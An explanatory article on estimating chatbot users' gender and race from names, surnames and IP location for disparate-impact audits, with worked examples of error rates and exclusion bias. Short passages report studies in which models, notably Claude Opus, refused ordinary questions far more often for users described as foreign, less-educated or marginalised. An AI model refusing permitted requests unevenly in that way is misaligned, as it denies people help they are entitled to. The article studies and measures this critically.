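# Estimating Who Uses a Chatbot Without Demographic Data, and What the Estimates Do to Fairness Audits

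## What a disparate-impact audit needs and what chatbot developers have

A disparate-impact audit compares how well a service works for different groups. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that appears neutral, such as a lending rule that never mentions race, produces worse results for one protected group than for another. The concept comes from American employment law, and auditors now apply it to credit, advertising and other automated decisions. For a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, an auditor might ask whether it gives less useful answers to women than to men, or refuses Black users' requests more often than white users'.

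To audit a chatbot for disparate impact, an auditor must know what the chatbot did for each user and which group the user belongs to. Developers store detailed records of conversations but rarely ask users for their gender, race or ethnicity. Researchers studying social media had the same problem more than a decade ago and estimated users' traits from names, photographs, locations and writing. Those estimates contain errors, which carry over into any comparison between groups.

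### The gap and the ratio

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men each ask a chatbot one question, and it refuses 60 of the women and 40 of the men. The refusal rates are 6% and 4%. The gap, meaning the difference in average outcome between the two groups, is 2 percentage points. The ratio is 1.5, so the chatbot refuses women 50% more often than men. If the auditor counts answers instead of refusals, the rates become 94% and 96%. The gap is still 2 points, but the ratio is now 0.98, which looks close to equal. When an outcome is rare, an audit that reports only a ratio can make the same records look alarming or trivial, depending on whether it counts refusals or answers.

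In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) measured such differences in Claude Opus, GPT-4 and Llama 3. They put a short biography of the supposed user before each multiple-choice question and marked each reply as correct, incorrect or refused. Claude Opus refused almost 11% of the time when the biography described a foreign, non-native English speaker with little formal education, about three times its 3.61% rate with no biography. The other two models showed no such increase. The researchers knew each user's group because they had written it into the prompt, but logs of real conversations don't include that label.

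### What counts as a worse answer

Loan decisions are fairly simple for an auditor to compare, since applicants fill in much the same form and the lender approves or declines. Chatbot replies are harder to compare because users can ask for anything, and a reply can be accurate and polite without being useful.

Refusal is the easiest outcome to count, but many replies help with part of a request and decline the rest, so *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) counts full refusals, partial refusals and compliance separately. It compares the groups that harmful prompts target, not the groups that users belong to. The models it tested often refused more when the target was a historically marginalised group. A higher refusal rate is not always worse, because refusing to write abuse about a group may well protect that group.

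Developers can measure factual errors only when a question has a known answer, and much of ordinary chat doesn't involve such questions. Task success, such as whether the code ran or the landlord replied to the letter, comes closest to what people mean by usefulness, but developers seldom learn whether the task succeeded. They get many user ratings, but only from people who choose to give them, and one group may complain more readily than another about the same answer.

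An audit's finding can depend on which outcome it measures. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), GPT-4 and a LLaMA model answered every career-advice prompt at nearly the same length for all the demographic identities tested, but the emotional warmth of the replies varied with the identity. Auditors would find no gap in those conversations if they measured refusals. If they measured tone, they would find a difference and would then have to argue that less warmth is a worse result.

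Groups also ask about different things, which can produce a gap like the 60 and 40 refusals in the earlier example. If the chatbot refuses 10% of medical questions and 2% of all others, whoever asks, and half of women's questions but only a quarter of men's are medical, it will refuse 6% of women's questions and 4% of men's. The chatbot treats identical questions identically, but women still get a smaller share of their questions answered. This gap fits the idea of disparate impact because a neutral practice has produced a worse result for one group. Whether the developer has a good reason for the practice is a separate question. An auditor who compares medical questions only with medical questions will find no gap. Both comparisons are legitimate, and an audit should state which one it reports.

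Such topic effects are large in practice. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) used PRISM, a collection of chatbot conversations with participants' demographic details. It compared pairs of users, varying whether they shared a demographic group and whether they shared a topic. Model behaviour consistently differed more between users on different topics than between users on the same topic. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) similarly reports that the content of a conversation changed companion chatbots' response style more than the user's demographics did.

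### What developers record

A usage trace is data that a service holds because someone used it. The fullest public account of a chatbot's usage traces is the developer's privacy policy. The table compares the data listed in OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) with what a social network such as Twitter offered to researchers.

| Kind of data | Chatbot account | Twitter account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Account name, sometimes a username | Public display name, possibly invented |
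| Age | Date of birth | Occasional mention in the profile |
| Location | General area from the IP address; precise position if the user shares it | Optional free-text place name |
| Text | Prompts, uploaded files, images and audio | Public posts |
| Activity | Dates and times of use, time zone, device, features used | Posting times, date of joining |
| Reactions | Feedback on replies; ad history on some plans | Likes and reposts |
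| Photograph | Optional | Common, and public |
| Friends | Only if the user connects a contact list or interacts with others | Public list of connections |
| Gender, race, ethnicity | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |

Anthropic keeps similar records. An earlier version of its *Privacy Policy* lists names, email addresses, phone numbers, conversations, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, access times and a location derived from the IP address. *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) adds the data Anthropic collects when it checks a user's age or identity and when people choose to join its studies and surveys.

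OpenAI asks users for their date of birth and also estimates their age to protect minors, but it would have to ask for or infer their gender and race. Privacy and discrimination law limits both asking and inferring, and OpenAI states that it does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about its users.

Chatbots lack public profiles of their users, but the text of conversations partly makes up for this. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. Users mostly wrote about work, habits and moods. Only 0.27% of the messages with personal information stated gender, so a developer who searched every conversation for such statements would find one for few users.

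### How social-media researchers came to infer demographics

Researchers first tried to predict demographics for bloggers. *How well can machine learning predict demographics of social media users?* (Cesare, Grant and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 91 studies, the earliest on age and gender from 2006 and the earliest on race and ethnicity from 2010. Researchers then turned to Twitter, which supplied the data for 57 of the 91 studies. Over 91% of its users kept their profiles and posts public, and researchers had begun to use tweets to forecast elections, film revenues and share prices. Such forecasts assume that the people tweeting resemble the people voting or buying.

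In *Understanding the Demographics of Twitter Users* (2012), Mislove, Lehmann and colleagues tested that assumption. From almost 55 million accounts, they kept the 3.28 million whose stated location was in the United States. They compared users' first names with American birth records and their surnames with the census. They matched the first names of 64.2% of the users, and 71.8% of those matched users had a male name. Populous counties had far more than their share of users.

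The researchers acknowledged weaknesses in the name method. People may invent names, one gender may be less willing to reveal a real name, and the name lists may cover one gender better than the other. They were more cautious with surnames. Only 18.5% of users had a surname that pointed to one racial or ethnic group with more than 95% certainty, so they compared counties with each other and did not directly compare Twitter's overall racial mix with the census. Cesare and colleagues later noted that nobody had checked these racial estimates against what individual users said about themselves.

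Other teams used different proxies, which are observed features that stand in for an unobserved trait. In *Who Makes Trends?*, Chakraborty, Messias and colleagues (2017) chose profile photographs because so many accounts lacked a usable name. They had to discard every account without exactly one recognisable face, which left about 1.7 million of 4 million American users. Name matching has since returned with chatbots, and OpenAI uses it to estimate the gender balance of ChatGPT's users.

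### People, accounts and messages

Most of this work tried to estimate a service's user mix, the share of its users in each demographic group. That requires deciding what to count. An account may serve a family or an office, and one person may hold two accounts or chat without logging in. In *Organizations are Users Too*, McCorriston, Jurgens and Ruths (2015) warned that accounts run by organisations can contaminate demographic studies of Twitter, and a chatbot login in one employee's name raises the same problem.

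Messages are another unit, and counting them gives more weight to people who write more. If 600 women send 10 messages each and 400 men send 30 each, women are 60% of the users but send a third of the messages. The best-known usage figures for ChatGPT are easy to mistake for shares of users. They come from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which analysed a sample of conversations from consumer accounts. A news summary, *What ChatGPT Users Want*, describes the service as most popular with people aged 18 to 25 because they sent 46% of the messages, but a smaller group of young people who write a great deal could also have sent that share. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* notes that the study also leaves out under-18s, people who were not logged in, and business and education accounts.

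Differences in how active users are can change the apparent demographic mix even when every demographic label is right. Chakraborty and colleagues found that the people who posted on a topic before Twitter listed it as trending often differed markedly from Twitter's users as a whole, with women, Black users and middle-aged users under-represented.

Heavy users can also distort a gap. Suppose 99 women send 10 messages each without a refusal, and one woman sends 1,010 messages and is refused 200 times. The refusal rate per message is 10%, but the average of the 100 women's individual rates is about 0.2%. The average over people is the better starting point for studying how a chatbot treats people, while the rate per message suits questions about the system's total output.

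### A correct user mix with a wrong gap

An accurate estimate of the user mix does not guarantee an accurate estimate of the gap, or vice versa. Estimating the mix requires only totals, in which opposite mistakes can cancel, but estimating the gap requires attaching the right outcomes to the right group.

In the earlier example, 1,000 women have 60 refusals and 1,000 men have 40. A program that guesses gender mislabels 200 of the women as men and 200 of the men as women. It still counts 1,000 of each, so its estimate of the user mix is exactly right. If the mislabelled people are refused at the usual rate for their true group, the 1,000 people labelled as women consist of 800 women with 48 refusals and 200 men with 8, a rate of 5.6%. The rate for the people labelled as men is 4.4%. The measured gap is therefore 1.2 percentage points, while the true gap is 2.

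Mislabelling can also widen the measured gap. If the 200 mislabelled women are the ones who ask only about non-medical matters, which the chatbot refuses 2% of the time, they account for 4 refusals and the other 800 women for 56. The measured rates become 6.4% and 3.6%, and the gap grows to 2.8 points, even though the estimated user mix is just as accurate as before.

### Measuring the errors

Researchers measure how often a method is wrong by comparing its output with self-reports, which are people's own statements of their gender, race, ethnicity or age. A subset of users whose self-reports are available is called a validation sample. Some methods output a hard label, which assigns each person to a single group, usually the most probable one. Others output a group probability, which is the estimated chance that a person belongs to a given group. Mislove and colleagues give the example of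 the surname Myers. In the 2000 census, 86% of people with that name were white and 9.7% were Black. Given 1,000 people named Myers, hard labels would count all of them as white, while group probabilities would give an expected count of 97 Black people.

A confusion matrix is a table that compares self-reports with hard labels. Zaman and Garimella used the language model Llama 3.3 to guess the gender of 1,057 ChatGPT users from their messages, after removing messages in which users openly identified themselves. The matrix below is calculated from their published rates, so the counts marked "about" may be off by a few. The "no label" column counts the users those rates leave in neither group.

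| Self-report | Labelled woman | Labelled man | No label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | about 180 | 165 | about 15 | 360 |
| Man | about 57 | about 620 | about 20 | 697 |
| Total | about 237 | about 785 | about 35 | 1,057 |

Coverage is the share of people to whom a method gives any label, here about 1,022 of 1,057 (97%). Recall is the share of a group's members whom the method labels correctly, here 180 of 360 women (50%) and 620 of 697 men (89%). Precision is the share of people given a label who belong to that group. Of the 237 people labelled as women, 180 were women, a precision of 76%. Precision for men was 79%.

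Low coverage can leave the user mix very uncertain. Mislove and colleagues' first-name list covered 64.2% of users. Even if every match was right, men could have made up anywhere from 46% to 82% of all users, depending on how many of the unmatched users were men.

Accuracy, the share of all people whom a method labels correctly, hides much of this. It is about 76% in the matrix above, but labelling everyone a man would give 66%. Cesare and colleagues found that studies reported accuracy more often than any other measure. They advised researchers to publish precision, recall or similar figures beside it, because accuracy mainly reflects performance on the larger group.

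The column totals show that women were 34% of these users but only 23% of those with a label. The 165 women whom the model labelled as men were also not a random sample, since Zaman and Garimella traced such errors largely to questions about software, engineering and finance. An auditor who relied on these labels would count the chatbot's replies to many women who asked about these subjects as replies to men.

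## Inferring gender from first names

Most first names belong overwhelmingly to one gender, at least within a single country and generation. A developer that stores account names can therefore estimate how many of its users are women by checking those names against public records. Researchers did this for Twitter users in 2012, and OpenAI does it for ChatGPT today. The method is cheap and needs no access to conversations, but its results depend on which records the developer uses and how it handles names whose gender is unclear from those records.

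### From account name to label

A program first has to find the given name. It strips titles, surnames and punctuation, lowercases the rest and usually removes accents, so "Dr. Zoë Martin" becomes "zoe". If the given name is only an initial, the program may use the middle name. Chatbot accounts can also have nicknames or company names, and the program can infer little from a company name such as "Northside Plumbing".

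The method then looks up the name in a table that gives the shares of women and men among recorded people with that name. American researchers often use the Social Security Administration's records of baby names. The World Gender Name Dictionary, which researchers use to count women among inventors, covers many countries. Companies such as Genderize.io sell access to their own databases, but *An Open-Source Cultural Consensus Approach to Name-Based Gender Classification* (2022) argues for free, open tools because they give researchers more control over their work. Some researchers now ask a language model instead of using a table.

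A fairly short table of names can cover most people, because a few names are very common. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of 100 years of first names in Israel's population registry. Names that occurred more than 100 times made up under 3% of distinct names but covered 91% of the people. A table would be almost useless in some societies, such as the Chuukese people of Micronesia, who traditionally give each child a unique name.

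Next, the program applies a threshold. *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) uses the name Leslie as an example. If 77% of recorded Leslies are women, a program with a 50% threshold labels every Leslie a woman and gets 23 in every 100 wrong. With a 95% threshold, it labels none of them. A developer that needs only a total can skip the threshold and count 77% of its Leslies as women, which works if its users resemble the people in the records.

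A stricter threshold leaves more people without a label. The developer can drop those people or assign them the more likely gender anyway. Gautam and colleagues object to both, because dropping people changes who is in the data and assigning the more likely gender repeats the same mistake across people with the same name.

### Country, birth year and script

Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in Germany and the United States. A developer that checks Italian users against American records will label most Andreas as women. A strict confidence threshold won't prevent this, because almost all Andreas in the American records are women. *Creating a World Gender Name Dictionary*, from the UN's intellectual property agency (WIPO), recommends combining a name dictionary with information about a person's origin, such as nationality.

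Birth year also matters because the gender associated with a name can change. Leslie was mostly a man's name in the United States a century ago and later became mostly a woman's name. A percentage of women calculated across all birth years will mislead about both the oldest and the youngest Leslies.

Chatbot developers often have a date of birth and an approximate location, so they can choose a suitable name table more easily than Twitter researchers could. But location is an imperfect guide to naming customs. If a man named Andrea moved from Milan to Boston, a developer who chose the American table based on his IP address would probably classify him as a woman.

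Some names lose their gender cues when people write them in Latin letters. Lockhart and colleagues give the example of two Mandarin names, the masculine 张伟 and the feminine 张薇, which both become "Zhang Wei". Wang, Cervantez and colleagues (2026) measured how common this problem is among 4.5 million scientists in *The Legibility Gap*. The free program gender-guesser assigned a gender to around 90% of Italian, English, German and Nordic names but only about 10% of Thai, Indonesian, Korean and Chinese names. Other tools showed much the same pattern. A developer whose users type their names in Chinese characters could do better if its name table includes those characters.

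Even the right table can give wrong estimates if women's share of a service's users differs greatly from their share of the people in the records. Suppose the records contain equal numbers of women and men, and 95% of the people with a certain name are women. If only 20% of a service's users are women, only about 83% of its users with that name will be women, assuming that people's names don't affect whether they join. Lockhart and colleagues report that women make up 56% of the American Sociological Association, but 83% of its section on sex and gender and 33% of its section on mathematical sociology. A single name table would probably underestimate the share of women in the first section and overestimate it in the second.

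### Testing the labels on 19,924 scholars

Lockhart and colleagues compared name-based gender labels with what people said about themselves. They emailed 139,882 authors who had published in sociology, economics and communication journals, and 19,924 of them (14%) took the survey. They then ran the authors' published names through four gender tools: Genderize.io, M3-Inference, and the R packages *gender* and *predictrace*. They used a 50% threshold and left out anyone a tool didn't label, so their error rates cover only people with a label.

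The most popular tool, Genderize.io, was wrong for 4.6% of people, and the most accurate, *gender*, for 4.4%. Genderize.io's errors were spread very unevenly, and it mislabelled women 3.5 times as often as men. The figures below for all men and all women are calculated from that ratio, the published group sizes and the overall error rate.

| Self-report | Share mislabelled by Genderize.io |
|---|---|
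| All respondents | 4.6% |
| Men | about 2% |
| Women | about 7% |
| Chinese men | 13% |
| Chinese women | 43% |
| Transgender people | 57% |
| Nonbinary people | 100% |

Genderize.io returns only "male" or "female", so it mislabelled every nonbinary respondent. The paper reports 139 of them in its text and 150 in a chart. This limit explains most of the tool's errors for transgender people, since 92% of the transgender respondents it mislabelled were nonbinary. It mislabelled 8% of transgender men.

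Across the whole sample, the tool's errors partly cancelled out. It labelled about 500 women as men and 200 men as women, which would lower the estimated share of women from 41.4% to 39.8%, leaving nonbinary people aside. The errors cancelled out much less for Chinese authors. In a group of 100 Chinese women and 100 Chinese men, the tool would label 57 of the women and 13 of the men as women, so it would estimate the share of women at 35% instead of 50%.

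The researchers repeated the analysis with a much stricter threshold of 99% and still found large differences between groups. A single correction for all Asian names would not have fixed the problem either, because women made up 88% of the Vietnamese people and 76% of the Chinese people whom the tool mislabelled, but only 46% of the Japanese people.

The researchers also tested four tools that infer race or ethnicity: *predictrace*, *wru* and two models from the package *ethnicolor*, which its developers built on voter records from Florida and North Carolina. Their overall accuracy ranged from 47% to 86% under generous scoring, which counted a label as correct if it matched any of the categories a person had chosen. Even so, the best tool, *predictrace*, was wrong for 55% to 80% of people in each of four groups: Black, Filipino, Middle Eastern or North African, and those who described their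 race as "Other". It was wrong for fewer than 10% of white, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese people. Its overall accuracy is high largely because the sample included 13,508 white scholars and only 536 Black scholars.

Chinese names thus indicated ethnicity clearly but gender poorly, so an auditor who tests one kind of label learns little about the other. Errors also varied within racial groups. Among Black and Indian scholars, having a parent with a doctorate was associated with more errors in one group and fewer in the other, but the paper's results and discussion sections contradict each other about which was which. An auditor who applied the same correction to every Black user would therefore still have uneven errors across social classes.

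### Error rates in a new population

Gautam and colleagues argue that researchers cannot know a method's error rate in a new population without asking people in that population about themselves. Lockhart and colleagues' respondents wrote for English-language academic journals and mostly lived in the United States, so the error rates measured on them are weak evidence about a service used mainly in India. Gautam and colleagues write that results not checked against self-reports "should not be taken seriously". They misreport one figure that their argument doesn't depend on, citing overall error rates of up to 86% from Lockhart and colleagues when 86% was the accuracy of the best race tool.

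Lockhart and colleagues largely agree. They write that to find the exact errors for a particular use, people would have to repeat their survey for that use. But they expect the error rates for specific groups, such as Chinese women, to carry over better than the overall rate, which changes with the mix of people.

That is reasonable when people in the new population use the same kinds of names, but chatbot users may not. Gautam and colleagues note that many Chinese speakers use Western names in conversation and at work. If a woman publishes as Wei Zhang and opens her chatbot account as Amy, Genderize.io will probably label her correctly on the chatbot. An auditor who borrowed the 43% error rate would then correct for mistakes the tool had not made.

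Some researchers find name-based estimates easier to defend for groups than for individuals. *Beyond Binary Gender Labels* (2024) recommends using self-reported gender to label individuals but considers name predictions useful in the aggregate. Lockhart and colleagues also recommend aggregate use, as long as researchers check for bias in the population they are studying. The small error in their own sample's overall share of women supports aggregate use. But the 15-point error for Chinese authors shows its limit, because adding more people does not cancel errors that mostly run in one direction.

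Gautam and colleagues go further and reject any findings about real people's gender that rest on names alone. This seems too strict for very large differences. If 80% of a service's classifiable names are masculine, its users are probably mostly men, even if the exact share is uncertain. Drawing the same conclusion from a share of 52% would require much stronger evidence.

Names are the right evidence for studying how people or chatbots react to a name, as in tests that change only the name in a prompt. But an auditor looking for disparate impact in usage records needs each user's own gender. Publishing only averages is a weaker defence there, because the auditor still has to match each person's outcomes to a gender label.

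### OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT

The best-known name-based estimates for a chatbot are for ChatGPT. Chatterji and colleagues, quoted in the blog post *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025), found that around 80% of weekly active users had typically masculine names in the first few months after its release in November 2022. By June 2025, users were more likely to have feminine names. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts the feminine share of classifiable names at 37% in January 2024 and 52% in July 2025. OpenAI reported a feminine majority for early 2026 in *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), and again that June in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

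The original study used American Social Security data and a worldwide list of masculine and feminine names (Orland, 2025, *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?*). OpenAI now publishes regular estimates in a data series called Signals. According to the version 1.0 data dictionary, OpenAI accepts a name only if more than 95% of the people with that name in its reference data have the same gender. It labels accepted names masculine or feminine, warns that these categories are not users' self-identified gender, and calculates each category's share of the two combined. The dictionary does not specify whether OpenAI uses separate tables for different countries or birth years.

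OpenAI used the 95% threshold in version 1.0, but it is unclear whether it still does. Version 3.0 excludes names that are not typically masculine or feminine, but its page, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026, updated in October 2026), gives no percentage.

In its June 2026 comparison, OpenAI also left out any country where it could classify the names of fewer than half the active users. Thailand, Indonesia and South Korea would fail this test if OpenAI's tables had the same weaknesses as gender-guesser. Among the remaining countries, Brazil, Colombia, Poland and Namibia leaned most strongly towards feminine names, and Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali leaned most strongly towards masculine names.

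The published figures do not all count the same thing, as the table below shows.

| Period | What OpenAI counts | Feminine share of classifiable names |
|---|---|---|
| First months after release | Weekly active users | about 20% |
| January 2024 | Users | 37% |
| July 2025 | Users | 52% |
| First quarter of 2026 | Users, in an analysis of messages | over half |
| June 2026 | Users active in the past week | over half |
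| Signals, monthly from July 2024 | Messages | varies by month |

Counting messages instead of users can change the share by itself, and OpenAI's descriptions don't always distinguish the two. On the Signals page, OpenAI describes its figures as an estimate of "how many people" with each type of name use ChatGPT, but the figures are shares of messages. The text of the June 2026 report ranks countries by messages, while the note to its chart refers to active users.

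Other accounts omit the reference to names. *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, where Chatterji works, describes early adopters as about 80% male. The evidence supports only the claim that about 80% of early users with a classifiable name had a typically masculine one.

OpenAI's sample is large enough to keep random error small. Version 1.0 uses 100,000 messages a month. If 60,000 of them each came from a different person with a classifiable name, the standard error of the feminine share would be about 0.2 percentage points. The random noise that OpenAI adds to protect privacy should matter little at that scale. The people whose names OpenAI excludes are a larger source of uncertainty.

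### How excluded names change the result

Suppose a chatbot has 2,000 users, of whom 900 (45%) are women and 1,100 are men. 70% of the women's names and 55% of the men's names pass the developer's threshold. Even though every name that passes is labeled correctly, the developer counts 630 women and 605 men, and reports that women are 51% of users.

This is exclusion bias. It arises whenever coverage, the share of people who receive a label, differs between women and men. If all the labels are correct, the size of the bias follows from a simple rule:

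reported ratio of women to men = true ratio × (women's coverage ÷ men's coverage)

In the example, the true ratio is 900 to 1,100, or 0.82. Women's coverage is 1.27 times men's, which raises the reported ratio to 1.04.

By the same rule, a five-point difference in coverage could produce the entire feminine majority in OpenAI's figures. If women and men each made up half of ChatGPT's users, and OpenAI could classify 65% of women's names and 60% of men's, the reported feminine share would be 52%. Coverage might instead be lower for women, in which case their true majority would be larger than reported. OpenAI has not published coverage by gender and could not measure it without asking users their gender.

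Exclusion is a much less plausible explanation for the early masculine majority. For an evenly divided user base to appear 80% masculine, men's coverage would have to be four times women's. Exclusion also cannot easily explain the shift towards women. If the true mix had stayed the same, women's coverage relative to men's would have had to more than quadruple between the launch and July 2025. The gender gap among users almost certainly narrowed a great deal, but the name data do not show whether women now outnumber men.

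Excluding names that can't be classified can also bias a global figure, even when the developer can classify the same share of women's and men's names within each country. For example, a chatbot might have the same number of users in two countries. In the first, 55% of users are women and the developer can classify 90% of names. In the second, 35% are women and it can classify 10%. Women are 45% of all users, but the developer would report 53%, because nine-tenths of the names it can classify come from the first country. These coverage rates match those Wang and colleagues found for European and East Asian names. ChatGPT's fastest growth has been in Africa and Asia, so the mix of names that OpenAI can classify may have changed over time.

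OpenAI's rule for omitting countries gives only weak protection against bias. If OpenAI can classify just over half of users' names in a country, and 52% of those are feminine, then women with classifiable names are about 26% of all users there. Women's true share could be from about 26% to 76%, depending on who the other users are. Such extremes are unlikely, but the rule still allows a bias of several percentage points.

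Decisions based on these figures can exclude the same people. Wang and colleagues asked 750 Americans to choose scholars for an advertising campaign. They told some of them what percentage of their choices were women, then let everyone add one more scholar. The feedback raised the share who added a woman from a Western country from 10.8% to 21.1%. The share who added a woman from an Eastern country rose only from 8.2% to 10.8%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Likewise, a chatbot developer that judged its progress by the experience of users with recognisably feminine names could improve its results without helping many other women.

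### Comparison with a survey

A survey offers a partial check because respondents report their own gender, so no name table is needed. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults in which 44% of men and 44% of women said they used ChatGPT. Women are slightly more than half of American adults, so equal rates imply they are about 51% of the country's adult ChatGPT users. This is close to the 52% OpenAI reported worldwide for July 2025.

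The survey is good evidence that roughly as many American women as men have used ChatGPT. It also supports the trend in the name data. In 2024, 39% of men and 28% of women told Pew they had used any chatbot, compared with 50% and 47% in 2026. Pew changed the question slightly between the surveys, but probably not enough to explain a shift of that size.

The Pew survey is too imprecise to show whether women are a small majority of ChatGPT users, even in the United States. If Pew had drawn a simple random sample with equal numbers of men and women, the true rates of use among men and women could still differ by nearly 3 percentage points in either direction, so women could make up anywhere from about 49% to 53% of American users.

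Pew also asked whether people *ever* use ChatGPT, whereas OpenAI counts either the people who used it in the past week or the messages they sent. For chatbots in general, 27% of men and 20% of women said they used one daily, which would make women only about 44% of daily users. Pew did not report daily use of ChatGPT by gender, and some of the difference may come from other products that men were more likely to use, such as Gemini (29% of men against 20% of women) and Copilot (22% against 13%). Still, ChatGPT could easily have as many women as men among its users but receive different numbers of messages from each group.

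The survey is even weaker evidence about users outside the United States. Suppose Americans make up 15% of ChatGPT's users and women are exactly 51% of them. Women's global share would then be 46% if they are 45% of users elsewhere, and 54% if they are 55%. The American result is consistent with both. A name table that works well for Americans may also fail for users in Jakarta or Seoul, and a comparison with Pew's American respondents would not detect those errors.

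In self-reports from other countries, the share of women varies widely. For *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected ChatGPT histories from 1,252 volunteers who also stated their gender. Women were 55% of the volunteers in Brazil, 47% in Nigeria, 24% in Pakistan and 23% in India. The results for Brazil and Pakistan point in the same direction as OpenAI's country comparison. But the researchers recruited everyone through a website for paid online tasks, so the percentages may reflect who does that work as much as who uses ChatGPT.

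Researchers also cannot use these data to test OpenAI's labels directly, because a program on each volunteer's computer removed names to protect their privacy before the files were uploaded. To run such a test, OpenAI would have to ask a random sample of users in each country for their gender, including people whose names it now excludes, and compare the answers with its name labels.

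## Inferring race and ethnicity from surnames and location

Families pass surnames down, so a surname is often a clue to a person's ancestry. In the 2020 census, 91% of Americans named Garcia identified as Hispanic, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026). Surnames such as Johnson and Brown are much less informative because many Black and white Americans share them. The standard American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), therefore combines a person's surname with the racial make-up of the place where they live.

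The RAND Corporation, a research institute, developed the usual version of this method in 2009 for health care data, and regulators and companies later adopted it. Two federal agencies relied on it in part for a $98 million settlement with Ally Financial over racially biased lending, according to Greengard and Gelman's *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023), and Meta built on it to reduce racial bias in its ad delivery.

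### How BISG combines a surname with a place

For each racial group, BISG multiplies two probabilities:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

P(race | surname) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group. P(place | race) is the share of the group's members nationwide who live in that place. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The program calculates the product for every group, then divides each product by the total so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

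The surname and location inputs both come from the census. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) covers about 156,600 surnames, each shared by at least 100 people. To calculate the location input, a researcher divides the number of, say, Asian people in a neighbourhood by the total number of Asian people, as *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022) explains.

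The formula comes from Bayes' rule plus one assumption. Bayes' rule alone would require P(place | race, surname), the chance that a person of a given race and surname lives in a given place, but the census doesn't publish that table. BISG uses P(place | race) instead, which gives the right answer only if surname and place are independent among people of the same race. For example, Black Americans named Washington must be as likely to live in a given neighbourhood as Black Americans named Brown.

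Suppose 30% of people with a certain surname are Black, 60% are white and 10% belong to other groups. One of them lives in a neighbourhood where Black people are four times as likely to live as people from any other group. Multiplying each group's share by its relative likelihood of living there gives 0.30 × 4 = 1.20 for Black, 0.60 for white and 0.10 for other. These sum to 1.90, so the probability that this person is Black is 1.20 ÷ 1.90, or about 63%. If the data include only the city, and Black people are 1.2 times as likely as others to live there, the probability is 0.36 ÷ 1.06, or about 34%.

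| Group | Surname only | Surname and city | Surname and neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 34% | 63% |
| White | 60% | 57% | 32% |
| Other | 10% | 9% | 5% |

About 10% of Americans have a surname too rare for the census table. BISG usually assigns them the national racial mix in place of P(race | surname), so their estimate is just the racial mix of their neighbourhood. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) found that 16–18% of Asian voters and 10–12% of Hispanic voters had unlisted surnames in voter records from Florida and North Carolina, compared with 6–11% of white voters.

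### Network location in place of a home address

Chatbot developers usually have an approximate location based on the user's IP address, so they are closer to the "city" column than the "neighbourhood" column. (The usage figures that OpenAI publishes are coarser still, with locations given only by country and US state.)

In the example, knowing the city changes the probability of being Black by only four points. A developer that assigns hard labels would label everyone in that city with that surname white, although about a third of them are Black. The label would change only if Black people were more than twice as likely as others to live in the place, which is common for neighbourhoods but much rarer for whole cities. Keeping the group probabilities would improve the estimated user mix, but the developer still would not know which users were Black, so it could not tell whether the chatbot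 refused them more often than other users.

*Can We Trust Race Prediction?* (Li, 2023) measured how much a finer location improves predictions. The test used 200,000 small-business owners who had stated their race when they received pandemic loans, sampled to match the national racial mix. A model that used only first and last names identified 71% of the Black borrowers. Adding the ZIP code area, which typically covers part of a city, raised this to 85%. The share of Asian borrowers identified rose only from 84% to 86%, because their names were already distinctive. A coarse location therefore reduces accuracy most for Black users. Developers could avoid much of this loss without a full street address. *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* notes that ZIP codes provide most of the benefit of location, although census blocks give the best results.

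An IP address can also point to the wrong place. A virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through a server, and the IP address shows that server's location, which may be in another state or country. Mobile carriers often route traffic through a regional hub, so a phone in a rural county can appear to be in a large city. If the person in the example connects through a city where Black people are half as likely to live as other people are, the probability that they are Black falls from 63% to about 18%.

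These mistakes probably affect some groups of users more than others. Employers often require a VPN for remote work, so location data may be less accurate for office workers than for people who use a chatbot on their home connection. A developer that holds billing addresses has them only for paying users, so using them would make the estimates more accurate for subscribers than for people on the free plan.

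### First names and letter patterns

First names can make up for some of the missing location data, especially for Black Americans, whose first names are often more distinctive than their surnames. An extension called BIFSG multiplies the BISG product by P(first name | race). It assumes that first name, surname and place are independent among people of the same race. If the person in the example has a first name twice as common among Black people as among others, the city-level probability that the person is Black rises from 34% to 51%.

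Until April 2026, the census offered no racial breakdown of first names, so researchers used a list based on mortgage applications. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues, 2021) points out that 82.6% of the people on that list were white and only 4.2% were Black. The list worked poorly for Black borrowers, whom it was supposed to help. In Li's test, BIFSG could produce an estimate for only 54% of them, compared with 95% for BISG.

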